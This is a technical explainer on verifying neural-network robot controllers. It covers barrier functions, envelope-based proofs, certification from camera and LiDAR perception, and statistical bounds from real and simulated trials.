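Many safety requirements have nothing to do with reaching a target. A robot that must never hit a wall needs a proof that it stays on the safe side, wherever it is going. A barrier function h provides one. It is negative at every unsafe state, and for a closed loop ẋ = f(x) it satisfies

∇h(x)·f(x) ≥ −αh(x) wherever h(x) ≥ 0,

for some constant α > 0. The left side is the rate at which h changes as the robot moves. The condition lets h fall, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero. A run that starts with a positive value h₀ still has at least h₀e^(−αt) at time t, so h never reaches zero.

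Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at speed v, and h is its distance d from the wall. Then h changes at the rate −v, and the condition becomes v ≤ αd. If α is 1 per second, the robot may drive at up to 2 metres per second when it is 2 metres from the wall, and at up to 0.5 metres per second when it is 0.5 metres away.

This assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. Real motors and brakes have limits, and a control barrier function takes them into account. For a plant ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u whose command u must stay in a set U, the condition is

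max over u in U of [∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u] ≥ −αh(x) wherever h(x) ≥ 0.

In words, every safe state must have at least one available command that keeps h from falling too fast. The expression is linear in u, so if U is a box or another shape with flat sides, the expression reaches its maximum at a corner of U, and the verifier only has to check the corners.

If the robot can accelerate or brake by at most 2 metres per second squared, the distance d no longer works as h. The command directly changes the speed, not the distance, so no command satisfies the condition when the robot is close and fast. Subtracting the stopping distance from d fixes this and gives h = d − v²/4. Under full braking, the distance and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so h stays constant and the condition holds. At 3 metres per second, the robot must be at least 2.25 metres from the wall. If worn brakes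 deliver only 1 metre per second squared, h falls even under full braking and the proof no longer applies.

A control barrier function shows that a safe command exists, but the network may output a different one. To certify the network, the verifier has to check the original condition with the network's own commands. As with V, researchers can train a network to serve as h, penalising violations at sampled states. The verifier then proves that, at every state in a box, either the condition holds or h is negative. It also has to prove that h is negative at every unsafe state, since otherwise the region that the robot never leaves could contain a collision. Software can also use h during operation to correct unsafe commands.

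The quadrotor's invariant level set is a proof of this kind, with h = 0.2 − V. It took 58 hours of computing for only six state variables.

### VerSAILLE

Control engineers have spent decades proving by hand which manoeuvres are safe. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents VerSAILLE, a method that reuses such proofs instead of training V or h from scratch. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for systems that combine a program's decisions with continuous motion. Engineers use it to prove that a control envelope keeps the system safe forever. A control envelope is a rule giving the permitted commands in each state. VerSAILLE uses the envelope to derive a condition on the network's inputs and outputs, and a network verifier then proves that the network always satisfies it.

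The robot approaching the wall gives an idea of what an envelope looks like. Suppose its controller picks a new acceleration u every 0.1 seconds. The envelope permits u if the robot could still stop before the wall after holding u until the next decision:

d − 0.1v − 0.005u² / u ≥ (v + 0.1u)²/4 for u ≠ 0,

where the middle term is simply 0.005u. At 3 metres per second, full acceleration is allowed from 2.87 metres away and constant speed from 2.55 metres. At 2.25 metres only full braking is allowed. Whatever permitted command the network chooses, the robot can still stop at the next decision, so by induction it never hits the wall. The network verifier needs to know nothing about motion or time. It just has to show that the network's command is permitted in every state from which the robot can still stop.

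Daggitt and colleagues' proof about the car in the crosswind divides the work in a similar way. In both cases, the condition on the network comes from a safety proof, so satisfying it is enough to guarantee safety. No such proof supported the hand-written properties of ACAS Xu.

Teuber and colleagues applied VerSAILLE to networks that generate climb and descend instructions for pilots. They proved some scenarios safe for unlimited time, whereas the ARCH benchmark on the same problem covers ten seconds. For unsafe scenarios, they listed every region that contains counterexamples. The drawback is that someone must first find an envelope and prove it safe, which is much easier for a car or an aircraft on a simple course than for a walking robot.

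### When safety and stability conflict

A robot that must reach a target without hitting anything needs both kinds of certificate, and the two can conflict. Suppose a robot can drive across a floor in any direction, and its controller commands its velocity. The target is at (0, 0), and a round pillar of radius 1 metre is centred at (3, 0). Let V be the squared distance to the target, and let h be the squared distance to the pillar's centre minus 1.

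At the point (4, 0), the robot touches the pillar on the side away from the target. If u₁ is the robot's velocity along the line through the pillar, V changes at the rate 8u₁ and h at the rate 2u₁. V falls only if u₁ is negative, but h is zero here, so the barrier condition requires u₁ to be at least zero. No command satisfies both conditions, however strong the motors are. A controller that prioritizes safety may stop at the pillar and stay there.

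If the controller is continuous, choosing a different V can move the problem but can't remove it. From some starting points the robot passes the pillar on the left, from others it passes on the right, and from the boundary between them it passes on neither side. Motor limits add more states where the two conditions can't both be met, because the commands that would meet them may be too strong for the robot to carry out.

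Engineers can avoid the conflict by choosing a level set of V that lies within the safe states. Here, any disc around the target with a radius below 2 metres stays clear of the pillar, so V alone proves both safety and convergence inside the disc. But this certificate does not cover robots that start behind the pillar.

### What a failed search means

A controller may be safe even if nobody finds a certificate, because the verifier may have run out of time. Shi, Li and colleagues' certificate for the quadrotor with lidar is valid, but α,β-CROWN had not proved it after 12 hours when it started from the whole box. It succeeded when it started from the smaller boxes left over from training. Faster hardware helps only up to a point, because checking whether a ReLU network is a Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete, as Yarbrough and colleagues proved. Other network verification has the same limit.

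Training can also fail by bad luck. In the two-stage paper's tests on a pendulum with a weak motor, each method had five runs from different random starting points. The older counterexample-guided method produced a valid certificate in three runs and certified training did so in two, while the two-stage method succeeded in all five. The pendulum was the same in every run, so the failures reflect the training methods.

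The search may also fail because it covers the wrong class of functions. For the system in which x₁ climbs to 810, mathematicians have proved that no polynomial is a Lyapunov function for the whole plane, although every run converges. Yarbrough and colleagues took about 8 seconds to find a ReLU network that meets the Lyapunov conditions on the box where both coordinates are between −10 and 10.

Even a genuine counterexample may only show that V is a bad choice. In the same system, V = x₁² + x₂² rises at the point (10, 10), but the run from that point still converges. For the 12-variable quadrotor, longer searches often found states that violated the Lyapunov condition, yet all one million simulated runs reached the target. Those states rule out that V as a certificate but leave open whether the controller is safe.

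## Can a controller that works from cameras or LiDAR be certified?

Almost every certificate so far assumes that the controller receives the robot's state, such as its lean or its distance from a wall. Many robots have to work out their state from camera images or from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. The sensor reading y then depends on the state x and on the surroundings e, which include lighting, weather and dirt on the lens:

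y = s(x, e), u = π(y).

A closed-loop proof has to bound the command u over a set of states, so it must account for every sensor reading that could occur in those states. For a camera, nobody has an equation for s, which gives the reading in each state. A camera-based controller also has far more inputs than any controller in the ARCH competition, since even a small colour image of 200 × 360 pixels contains 216,000 numbers.

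Researchers avoid this problem by replacing the sensor s with a model that a verifier can analyze. The result holds for the real robot only if the model covers what the real sensor reports, and the proof can't establish this.

### Small pixel changes and real changes

For a camera, a local robustness proof covers small changes to every pixel. Suppose brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the proof allows each pixel to change by up to 0.05. Ordinary sensor noise stays within that limit, but evening light that dims a white runway marking from 1 to 0.8 exceeds it. Raising the limit to 0.5 would cover the dimming, but the permitted images would then include the same uniformly grey image for every position of the aircraft, and no controller can steer correctly in every position from that one image. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz,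 Corso and colleagues, 2021) gives lighting and skid marks as examples of changes that pixel noise doesn't cover.

The alternative is to describe a change to the image by its cause. A change in contrast, for example, turns a pixel's brightness b into 0.5 + c(b − 0.5). If c ranges from 0.5 to 2, this one number describes large changes across the whole image, and the verifier can treat it as one more input. Researchers call such changes semantic, and have described blur, fog and the angle of the sun in similar ways.

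This works when someone has anticipated the cause and can put a range on it. Dirt can cover any part of the lens in any shape, so a few numbers describe it poorly. An unfamiliar object, such as a mattress on the runway, has no parameter.

### Geometric models and learned noise

LiDAR is easier to model than a camera. If a wall is 2 metres to the robot's side, a beam at 30 degrees to the perpendicular travels 2/cos 30° = 2.31 metres before it hits the wall. One such formula per beam gives the full set of readings from the robot's position, and a reachability tool can include these formulas in its calculation. Cameras can also be modelled geometrically. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier landing study that used the camera's perspective. The method gave strong guarantees but needed expert work and suited only that application.

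The proof then covers a robot with an ideal sensor in a building that matches the map. A polished metal surface can break the ideal-sensor assumption by reflecting a beam away, so that the sensor reports open space where there is a wall. This happened to the F1/10, a one-tenth-scale racing car, which crashed in a real corridor with controllers that had passed verification with ideal LiDAR.

Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, kept the geometric model and learned the deviations from it. For the F1/10 car, they reduced each scan from 1,081 beams to 21 and trained a network to predict which beams would be lost at a given position. Their model sets those beams to the sensor's maximum range. They also trained a denoiser, a network that tries to restore the ideal scan before the controller receives it. With both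 networks in the loop, they proved that the car gets round a right-hand turn from any start within a narrow band in the middle of the corridor.

The evidence for the noise model is thin. Waite and colleagues had 115 real drives and trained on all of them, so they had no separate test set. The version they used in the proof labelled every beam correctly in 87% of scans. On average, the controller steered almost the same way on modelled scans as on real ones, but sometimes the two commands differed by the full steering range of 30 degrees, and the proof doesn't cover the real scans in those cases.

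Waite and colleagues' second case was Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The noise was blur and changing contrast, which are easier to learn because they vary smoothly. Position estimates from the modelled images stayed within 0.09 of those from the simulator's own images, or 5% of the car's range of positions. They proved that the car reaches the top for every blur and contrast level in the chosen ranges. Although the images had only 20 × 30 pixels, the blur proof required 2,057 pieces, which took an average of 17 hours each.

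### Images from a generative network

The best-known proof with a camera concerns TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's sideways position and heading on a runway from a camera on the wing. A simple formula then sets the steering. Katz, Corso and colleagues verified it in four stages:

1. They trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images resembling its training data, on 10,000 pictures from a flight simulator. It draws the runway from the aircraft's position, its heading and two extra numbers, which stand for variation such as where the painted dashes fall.
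2. They connected the GAN's output to TaxiNet's input. The combined network has four inputs instead of an image.
3. They divided all positions and headings into 16,384 cells and bounded the steering angle in each cell.
4. They followed the aircraft from cell to cell, as in an ordinary reachability proof.

If the aircraft starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, it gets close to the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there. It may leave the runway first if it starts near the edge, pointing outwards.

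The proof required reducing the 200 × 360 colour images to greyscale images of 8 × 16 pixels and replacing the GAN with a smaller network that imitates it (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024, *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*). The training images all came from one 200-metre stretch of one simulated runway.

The guarantee covers every image that the generator can produce. To check whether these include real images, Katz and colleagues computed the distance from each training picture to the nearest image the generator could produce. They found that one candidate generator drew only the gaps between the painted dashes, so a proof using it would not have covered images with dashes. But the check uses only training pictures, and even the better generator rarely matches one exactly. A real picture that made TaxiNet steer outside the computed range, for example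 because of a skid mark or a patch of snow, would disprove the assumption that the guarantee extends to real images.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, studied a harder problem, a car that has to brake for a stationary obstacle. They divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. The earlier method of Cai, Fan and Bak had left 38% of the cells undecided with a GAN that generates greyscale images. Akinwande and colleagues decided all 10,000 in 1,043 hours on a graphics card, proving 6,536 safe and finding a failure in each of the other 3,464.

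That proof is complete, but the GAN images it relies on hardly resemble the driving simulator's. Their structural similarity is 0.449, where 1 means identical. The GAN reproduces the average brightness but loses most of the scene. Akinwande and colleagues therefore built a world model, a network that learns to predict what a robot's sensors will report. It generates colour images from the car's state and a few numbers that each represent a physical condition, such as the lighting, and its similarity score is 0.823. With it they proved 4,677 cells safe and found failures in 3,498. Nearly all of the remaining cells were still unanalysed. To make the analysis feasible, they replaced the benchmark's perception network with a simpler one, whose distance estimates are off by 0.38 metres on average, compared with 0.17 metres for a network of the original design and size.

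Physical parameters make the assumption easier to test. A tester can set up lighting within the stated range and check whether the real camera leads to a different command, which isn't possible with a GAN's unlabelled extra numbers. However, Akinwande and colleagues used only simulated frames, and they state that no formal guarantee connects their model to a camera.

### Perception contracts

Another approach assumes a bound on the perception error and leaves images out of the proof. For example, a camera might estimate the balancing robot's lean to within 0.1 degrees. The requirement was a lean of at most 2 degrees throughout and at most 0.5 degrees from the fifth step on. In the worst run, the robot starts at 2 degrees and the camera always underestimates the lean by 0.1 degrees. Over the next five steps, the robot leans 1.7, 1.37, 1.007, 0.654 and 0.443 degrees, which meets the requirement.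 With an error of 0.2 degrees, the lean at the fifth step is 0.523 degrees, which is too large. This controller can tolerate an error of at most about 0.17 degrees.

A perception contract generalises this bound. It assigns to each state x a set M(x) of permitted estimates and has to meet two conditions, which Li, Yang and colleagues call conformance and correctness:

- Conformance: in every state and every covered environment, the real perception module's estimate lies in M(x).
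- Correctness: the closed loop meets its requirement whichever estimates from M(x) the controller receives.

A verifier can prove correctness because this condition involves only the plant, the controller and M. Conformance involves the camera, so engineers test it on samples. A larger M makes conformance easier to achieve but correctness harder to prove.

Li and colleagues applied this to an aircraft that lands by camera, starting 2.3 kilometres out. Their program began with a wide range of ambient light and sun angles and removed conditions until it could prove that the aircraft stays in its approach corridor under the remaining ones. Those conditions form an irregular set. In nearly normal light, a sun 0.25 to 0.4 radians off the runway's direction caused so much glare that the software couldn't find the runway's key points, but the same sun angles helped in dimmer light. In simulation,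 the aircraft stayed in the corridor in all 30 landings under the accepted conditions and left it in eight of ten under the rejected ones.

However, the estimates satisfied the contract in only 92.4% of 40,000 samples. The theorem requires conformance in every state the aircraft can reach, so its premise is known to be false, and the evidence for safe landing comes from simulation. In a second case, a drone flying through gates, Li and colleagues achieved only 72.4% conformance.

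In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) show what a broken contract can lead to. They simulated 54 cruise-control scenarios, combining three roads, three controllers and six kinds of weather. With perfect perception, all 54 were safe. With real detection networks for cars and lanes, 45 were unsafe, including every scenario in fog or rain. They then used a contract in reverse, to compute from each estimate the set of true states that could have produced it. The controller acts as if the car were in the riskiest of those states. This made 33 of the 45 scenarios safe and lengthened the drives by only 2.8%. In the other 12, the logs included true states outside the computed set, which had contained the true state 91.2% of the time on test data.

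### Bounds estimated from data

If no error bound holds every time, engineers can look for one that holds with a stated probability. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) does this for Mountain Car with blurred images. It uses conformal prediction, which calculates a bound on future errors from past ones.

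They noticed that the error depends heavily on where the car is. A single bound for the whole hill would have to cover the error at the worst location, which would enlarge the reachable set at every step. So they divided the hill into regions and computed a bound for each, with a 95% probability that all the bounds hold throughout a 90-step run. A reachability tool then treated these bounds as certain.

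With seven regions, the reachable sets had a total width of 4.36, compared with 5.51 for the best earlier method, which varies the bound over time. The computation took 256 hours instead of 48. In 2,000 test runs, the errors stayed within the bounds 95.2% of the time.

The reachability step is a proof, but the overall guarantee is probabilistic and assumes that new runs come from the same distribution as the 2,000 calibration runs. The perception network was trained on images without blur, so the method can handle a change from the training conditions if the calibration runs include it. Heavier blur than in those runs would invalidate the bound, and so could a new controller that takes the car through different states. Geng and colleagues also applied the method to a small racing car with LiDAR, where the error depends jointly on position and orientation.

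### Barrier functions in a latent space

With the last substitute, the certificate applies to a learned representation of the camera images. An encoder network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called a latent, and a second network predicts how the latent changes when the robot acts. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) learn a safety value for each latent and action and use it as the barrier function, so nobody has to write an equation for the unsafe states.

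Even a perfect barrier of this kind would prove safety only for the latent model. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, explain that a proof about the real robot also needs two safety margins, one for errors in the predicted latents and one for different real situations that the encoder maps to the same latent. If an obstacle is 1 metre away in one such situation and 0.2 metres away in another, a certificate for the first carries over to the second only with a margin of 0.8 metres. Computing either margin requires the true state, which the robot doesn't have.

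Mootz and colleagues tested how much information the encoder discards. In their test, a planner steers a ball through a maze containing a randomly placed block that appears only in the camera image. A safety filter checks each action and brakes if the action looks dangerous. They built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. They set each filter they tested to accept about 2% of dangerous actions.

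| Latent used by the filter | Pairs told apart | Dangerous actions accepted, all | Dangerous actions accepted, block only | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's own | 0% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30% |
| The planner's, retrained with safety labels | 10% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% |
| From a separate safety encoder | 86% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16% |

The planner's encoder had dropped the block, although it was in plain view. Its filter still met the 2% target because most dangers came from the walls. Mootz and colleagues point out that no filter can fix this, since it receives the same inputs whether or not the block is there.

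Latent barriers have trouble even without a camera. In *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning*, Ravula and Ramesh (2026) trained one for a seven-joint arm, using a latent space that encodes joint angles and hand position. The arm reached its target without a collision in 75.6% of trials with one fixed obstacle, but in 33% with random obstacles. They blame the training data, which came from a planner that ignored obstacles and so visited different states from the corrected planner. They trained the barrier to satisfy the barrier conditions on samples but did not prove that the conditions hold, so it does not guarantee safety.

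### Is a separately tested perception module enough?

Many engineers would reply that this modelling is unnecessary. They would test the perception module until its error bound is well established, prove the rest of the loop safe for any error within that bound, and combine the two results. This treats perception like an ordinary sensor, which also comes with an error specification. The proof doesn't grow with the perception network, and the network can change without a new proof as long as it meets the same bound. The cruise-control results support handling perception separately, because the controllers were safe in all 54 scenarios once perception was perfect.

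I think the structure of this argument is right, but testing can't establish as much as the argument requires. Suppose a module processes 40,000 independent test images with no error outside the bound. By the calculation used earlier for 1,000 trials without a fall, its true miss rate could still be about 0.0075%, or about five misses per hour at 20 images per second. Even that estimate assumes that the test images resemble those on the road. An average can also hide a particular danger, as the overall rate of 1.8% hid the 15.3% rate for the block.

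The timing of the misses matters as much as their number. Consecutive images look alike, so glare that spoils one will probably spoil the next. An average of five misses per hour could mean one bad estimate every 12 minutes, or a five-second failure every 20 hours. If the balancing robot is leaning by 0.4 degrees, one false reading of zero is harmless, since the lean only grows to 0.44 degrees. After 27 such readings in a row, the lean passes 5 degrees and the motor can no longer bring the robot upright.

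A contract could allow for this by limiting how many consecutive estimates may miss, and a verifier could then prove that the robot survives that many. Testers would have to measure how long failures last on continuous drives instead of the share of bad images. Geng and colleagues' bounds come closest because they apply to whole runs, but one run in 20 may still break them.

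## What can be promised from trials when no proof is possible?

The largest robot controllers are vision-language-action models such as OpenVLA, which follow spoken or written commands like "put the carrot on the plate". Reachability tools can't handle networks of that size. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) points out that formal methods also need a model of the environment and put strict limits on the structure of the policy. Many of these policies learn by imitating people who steer the real robot by remote control, so there may be no equations for the things around the robot, such as a towel or a kitchen. Engineers therefore run the robot repeatedly and count the failures. Statistics can turn that count into a guarantee, though a weaker one than a proof.

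### The zero-failure bound

The earlier bound of 0.3% for 1,000 trials without a fall is one case of a general formula. If a robot's true failure rate is p, the probability of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After a large number n of trials without a failure, the tester can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n.

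| Clean runs | Failure rate is below |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The 95% confidence level applies to the method, not to the individual robot. If many testers used the method, at most about one in 20 would state a bound below their robot's true failure rate.

Showing with 95% confidence that a robot fails in at most 0.1% of runs takes 2,995 independent runs without a failure. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language-action models on real robots, took over 20 hours for about 800 runs of 90 seconds each, spread over seven models. At that pace, 2,995 runs of one model on one task would take 75 hours, not counting the time to put the objects back. If the robot fails once, the tester needs about 4,740 runs in total for the same bound.

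The formula also assumes that the tester fixed the number of runs in advance. If a robot fails one run in five and the tester restarts the count after every failure, the tester will get 20 clean runs in a row after about 430 runs on average, and could then report a failure rate below 14%. Vincent and colleagues recommend writing down the test plan before the first run. They also warn against conditions that change during testing, such as the light at sunset. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that runs sharing a setup or an operator may be correlated, in which case 300 runs contain less information than 300 independent ones.

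### What recent robot studies can claim

Most learned policies fail often enough that the tester has to bound an intermediate success rate. By the same reasoning, the lower bound is the success rate at which a result at least as good as the one observed would have a probability of only 5%. Vincent and colleagues tested a policy that pours ice from a red cup into a sink, in surroundings that differed from those in its training. It succeeded in 38 of 50 runs, so its success rate is at least 64.1% with 95% confidence. With a second red object in view, it succeeded in 4 of 50, and the lower bound fell to 3.5%.

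Newer studies often use fewer runs per task. *HAF-VLA* (2026) evaluated humanoid robots with 10 real runs per method and task. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) used 360 real runs to test what happens when somebody moves the camera. These are some of their results, with two-sided 95% intervals:

| Test | Successes | Interval for the success rate |
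|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, baseline policy, hardest tasks | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| Humanoid, baseline policy, best task | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Arm closing a laptop, new policy, unseen camera positions | 30 of 30 | 89–100% |
| Arm, three tasks, baseline policy, familiar camera positions | 80 of 90 | 81–94% |
| Arm, three tasks, baseline policy, unseen camera positions | 48 of 90 | 43–63% |

The last two rows concern the same policy. Anyone who had tested it only with familiar camera positions could have correctly reported a success rate of at least 81%, but that figure would not have applied to a robot whose camera had moved. Even the last interval is probably too narrow, because each task used only three unseen positions, and ten runs from each give little information about other positions.

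*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, is the most careful of these evaluations. The team made 1,800 real-world runs, 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition, and the robot's operator did not know which policy was in control. The team concluded that many of the effects it found could be measured only with more runs than usual, and that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise.

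A second group of people rechecked about a quarter of the team's runs and disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.3% of cases. With that much disagreement, a tester can't establish a failure rate of 0.1%, however many runs there are. The intervals also apply only to one trained network, because the team did not measure how much the results would vary if they trained it again.

A bound also covers only what the tester counted. In *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots*, Valle, Lu and colleagues (2025) examined 908 successful runs and argue that success rates miss how well the robot performed the task. For example, a robot that knocks over a glass before putting a carrot on a plate is usually counted as successful. For a safety claim, the tester should count violations of a written specification, such as a signal temporal logic (STL) formula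 evaluated on each run's log.

### Comparing two policies

Developers more often want to know whether a new policy is better than the old one, and this takes more runs than most people expect. According to *Physical AI*, reliably telling a success rate of 60% from one of 70% requires about 356 runs of each policy. With a conventional test, the developer also has to choose the number of runs beforehand, because adding runs until the difference looks significant makes a false positive more likely.

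Sequential tests allow the developer to look at the results after every run and stop early. The version in Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, works like a series of bets. The evidence for the new policy starts at 1. After each pair of runs, one per policy, the developer multiplies it by

1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀),

where r₁ and r₀ are the new and old policies' scores, between 0 and 1, and ξ is a stake between 0 and 1 chosen before the pair. With a stake of 0.5, the evidence grows by half when only the new policy succeeds, halves when only the old one does, and otherwise stays the same. The developer declares the new policy better once the evidence reaches 20. Eight pairs in a row that only the new policy wins are enough, since 1.5⁸ = 25.6.

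If the new policy is no better, the evidence doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, it then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the developer checks.

*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents an earlier test called STEP, which accepts only success-or-failure results but needs fewer runs for them. In one experiment, two versions of a towel-folding policy succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 runs each, and STEP would have identified the better one after 19. Octo and OpenVLA, two openly available models, succeeded at putting a carrot on a plate 68% and 76% of the time. After 100 runs of each, none of the tests could show which was better.

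Scoring partial credit can reduce the number of runs needed to reach a decision. On five real tasks from the Toyota study, with a budget of 500 runs, STEP used 376. The 2026 test used 286 when it scored the share of subtasks completed, and it reached a decision on two tasks that STEP had left undecided. Partial credit helps developers choose a policy but is less useful for safety, because a policy can complete more subtasks on average and still drop the knife more often.

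### Conformal prediction

Sometimes an engineer needs a bound on an error instead of a failure rate. Planning a route around obstacles, for example, requires a bound on how far the robot may stray from its predicted path. Conformal prediction, which Geng and colleagues used for camera errors, can supply such a bound.

Suppose the engineer has 99 past errors and can accept a 10% chance that the next one exceeds the bound. The engineer sorts the errors and uses the 90th smallest as the bound. If nothing distinguishes the next error from the past 99, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among them all. It exceeds the bound only if its rank is between 91 and 100, which has a probability of 10%. The argument doesn't depend on how the errors arise, so it works for a network of any size.

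The 10% miss rate is an average over possible sets of past errors. With 99 past errors, the actual miss rate of a particular bound typically lies between 7% and 13%. A smaller miss rate requires more data, with at least 999 past errors needed for 0.1%. As Vincent and colleagues note, conformal bounds also do not account for the tail of the distribution. An error that exceeds a 9-centimetre bound could be 10 centimetres or 10 metres.

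"Nothing distinguishes it" means that the errors are assumed to be exchangeable, so all orderings of the 100 errors are equally likely. A robot can violate this assumption by using the bound. Suppose the engineer collects 99 errors while the robot drives slowly, spread evenly between 0 and 10 centimetres. The bound is then about 9 centimetres. This lets the planner keep a smaller distance from obstacles than before, and it finds a gap it can take at twice the speed. If errors double with speed, they now range from 0 to 20 centimetres, and 55% of them exceed the bound. New data collected at the higher speed would give a bound of 18 centimetres. With that bound, the planner might reject the gap and slow the robot down again, so the new data would no longer match how the robot drives either.

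Errors from one continuous run are also correlated, and they drift as the wind or the load changes. *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) gives both as reasons to weight recent errors more heavily in the conformal bounds used in its drone's online barrier function. This weighting reduces the effect of drift but doesn't eliminate it, and it also limits how low a miss rate the bounds can guarantee. If each error counts 10% less than the one after it, all the past errors together weigh no more than nine equally weighted ones, and no finite bound can guarantee a rate below 10%.

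### Guarantees for new environments

The zero-failure bound needs fresh runs. A policy's results on the objects or rooms it trained on don't count, because training selected the policy for doing well on exactly those. PAC-Bayes theory ("probably approximately correct", combined with a prior as in Bayesian statistics) makes it possible to use the training results anyway, by charging for the selection. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, applied it to robots. Before training, the engineer fixes a probability distribution P₀ over policies, and training changes it into another distribution, P. With probability at least 1 − δ,

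true failure rate ≤ training failure rate + √[(KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N],

where N is the number of training environments and KL measures how far training moved the distribution. With 1,000 environments and δ = 0.01, the square root adds 6.6 percentage points even if training changed nothing. If KL is 10, it adds 9.7. Training minimises the whole right-hand side, so it changes the policy only where the improvement is worth the charge.

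Majumdar and colleagues used 1,000 simulated obstacle courses to guarantee that a small drone would get through at least 88.6% of new ones without a collision. On real courses it succeeded in 18 of 20 flights, which is consistent with the guarantee, although those flights alone would support a guarantee of only about 72%. Using 2,000 training objects, they guaranteed a lower success rate, 70.6%, for a simulated arm that grasps objects. *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning* (Ren, Veer and Majumdar, 2020) obtains stronger guarantees than earlier work of this kind, for tasks such as grasping mugs, by deriving P₀ from human demonstrations. *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) uses generative models to supply P₀.

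When fresh environments are available, testing the policy in them gives a tighter bound than PAC-Bayes does. Suppose a policy fails in 20 of 1,000 environments. If it did not train on them, its true failure rate is below about 3.3% with 99% confidence. If it did, the formula above gives a bound of 8.6% at best, and the tighter version that Majumdar and colleagues use for their final figures gives 4.4% at best. PAC-Bayes is therefore most useful when environments are so scarce that the engineer can't set any aside for testing.

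Its guarantee is also an average over policies drawn at random from P and over environments drawn from the same distribution as the training set. Nobody knows whether the mugs in a particular kitchen come from that distribution. Majumdar and colleagues also derive a version for a shifted distribution, but the engineer has to supply a limit on the size of the shift. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that typical reinforcement learning violates the basic theorem's assumptions of independent data and bounded losses. *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2025) uses networks whose structure guarantees stability and leaves only the expected performance to the statistical bound.

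### How much simulated trials can add

Many trials are easy to run in simulation, but a bound from simulation alone holds only for the simulator. The Toyota team made over 47,000 simulated runs and found that the real robot succeeded more often than the simulated one on two of three tasks. The team traced one of these differences to the simulator cutting runs off too early, but could not explain the other.

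In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) use a few real runs to correct the success rate estimated in simulation. For example, a policy might succeed in 90% of 10,000 simulated runs. The tester then recreates 50 of those situations in reality, and the robot succeeds in 40 of them, compared with 45 in simulation. The real success rate in these 50 situations is 10 percentage points lower, so the tester lowers the overall estimate from 90% to 80%.

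The typical error of this estimate is 4.2 points, compared with 5.7 for the 50 real runs alone. Almost all of that error comes from the correction, so a million more simulated runs would hardly reduce it. Badithela and colleagues needed 20% to 25% fewer real runs in their experiments. They also describe a case in which simulation and reality differed so much that the simulated runs did not help.

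The method helps even less with rare failures. Even if the simulator and the real robot agree in all 50 situations, by the zero-failure bound the real robot could still fail in up to 5.8% of the situations where the simulated one succeeds. The bound on the real robot's failure rate can't go below that, even if the simulated failure rate is one in 100,000.

### Every case in a model, or the average case in reality

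CORA's proof for the quadrotor in the ARCH competition covers every starting state in the given set, including combinations that no tester would think to try, but it applies only to a set of equations. Three hundred flights of a real quadrotor without a failure would include the effects of worn propellers, late sensor readings and other things nobody had modelled. They would establish a failure rate below 1%, averaged over conditions like those of the test.

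A low average failure rate can hide a condition in which the robot always fails. If a household robot always fails at glass tables and one home in 200 has one, its overall failure rate is 0.5%, but the rate for owners of glass tables is 100%. Three hundred runs in randomly chosen homes would have a 22% chance of finding no failures. Testers can make 300 runs at glass tables to obtain a separate bound, but each further condition requires another 300 runs, and they have to think of it first. A learned attacker like the one that made ANYmal fall can find such conditions, but the failures it finds don't show how often the robot would meet them.

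Developers of self-driving cars have used importance sampling, which simulates dangerous conditions more often than they really occur and then gives them less weight in the result. Badithela and colleagues point out that the real frequency of conditions is difficult to model, and that mistakes in that model bias the guarantee.

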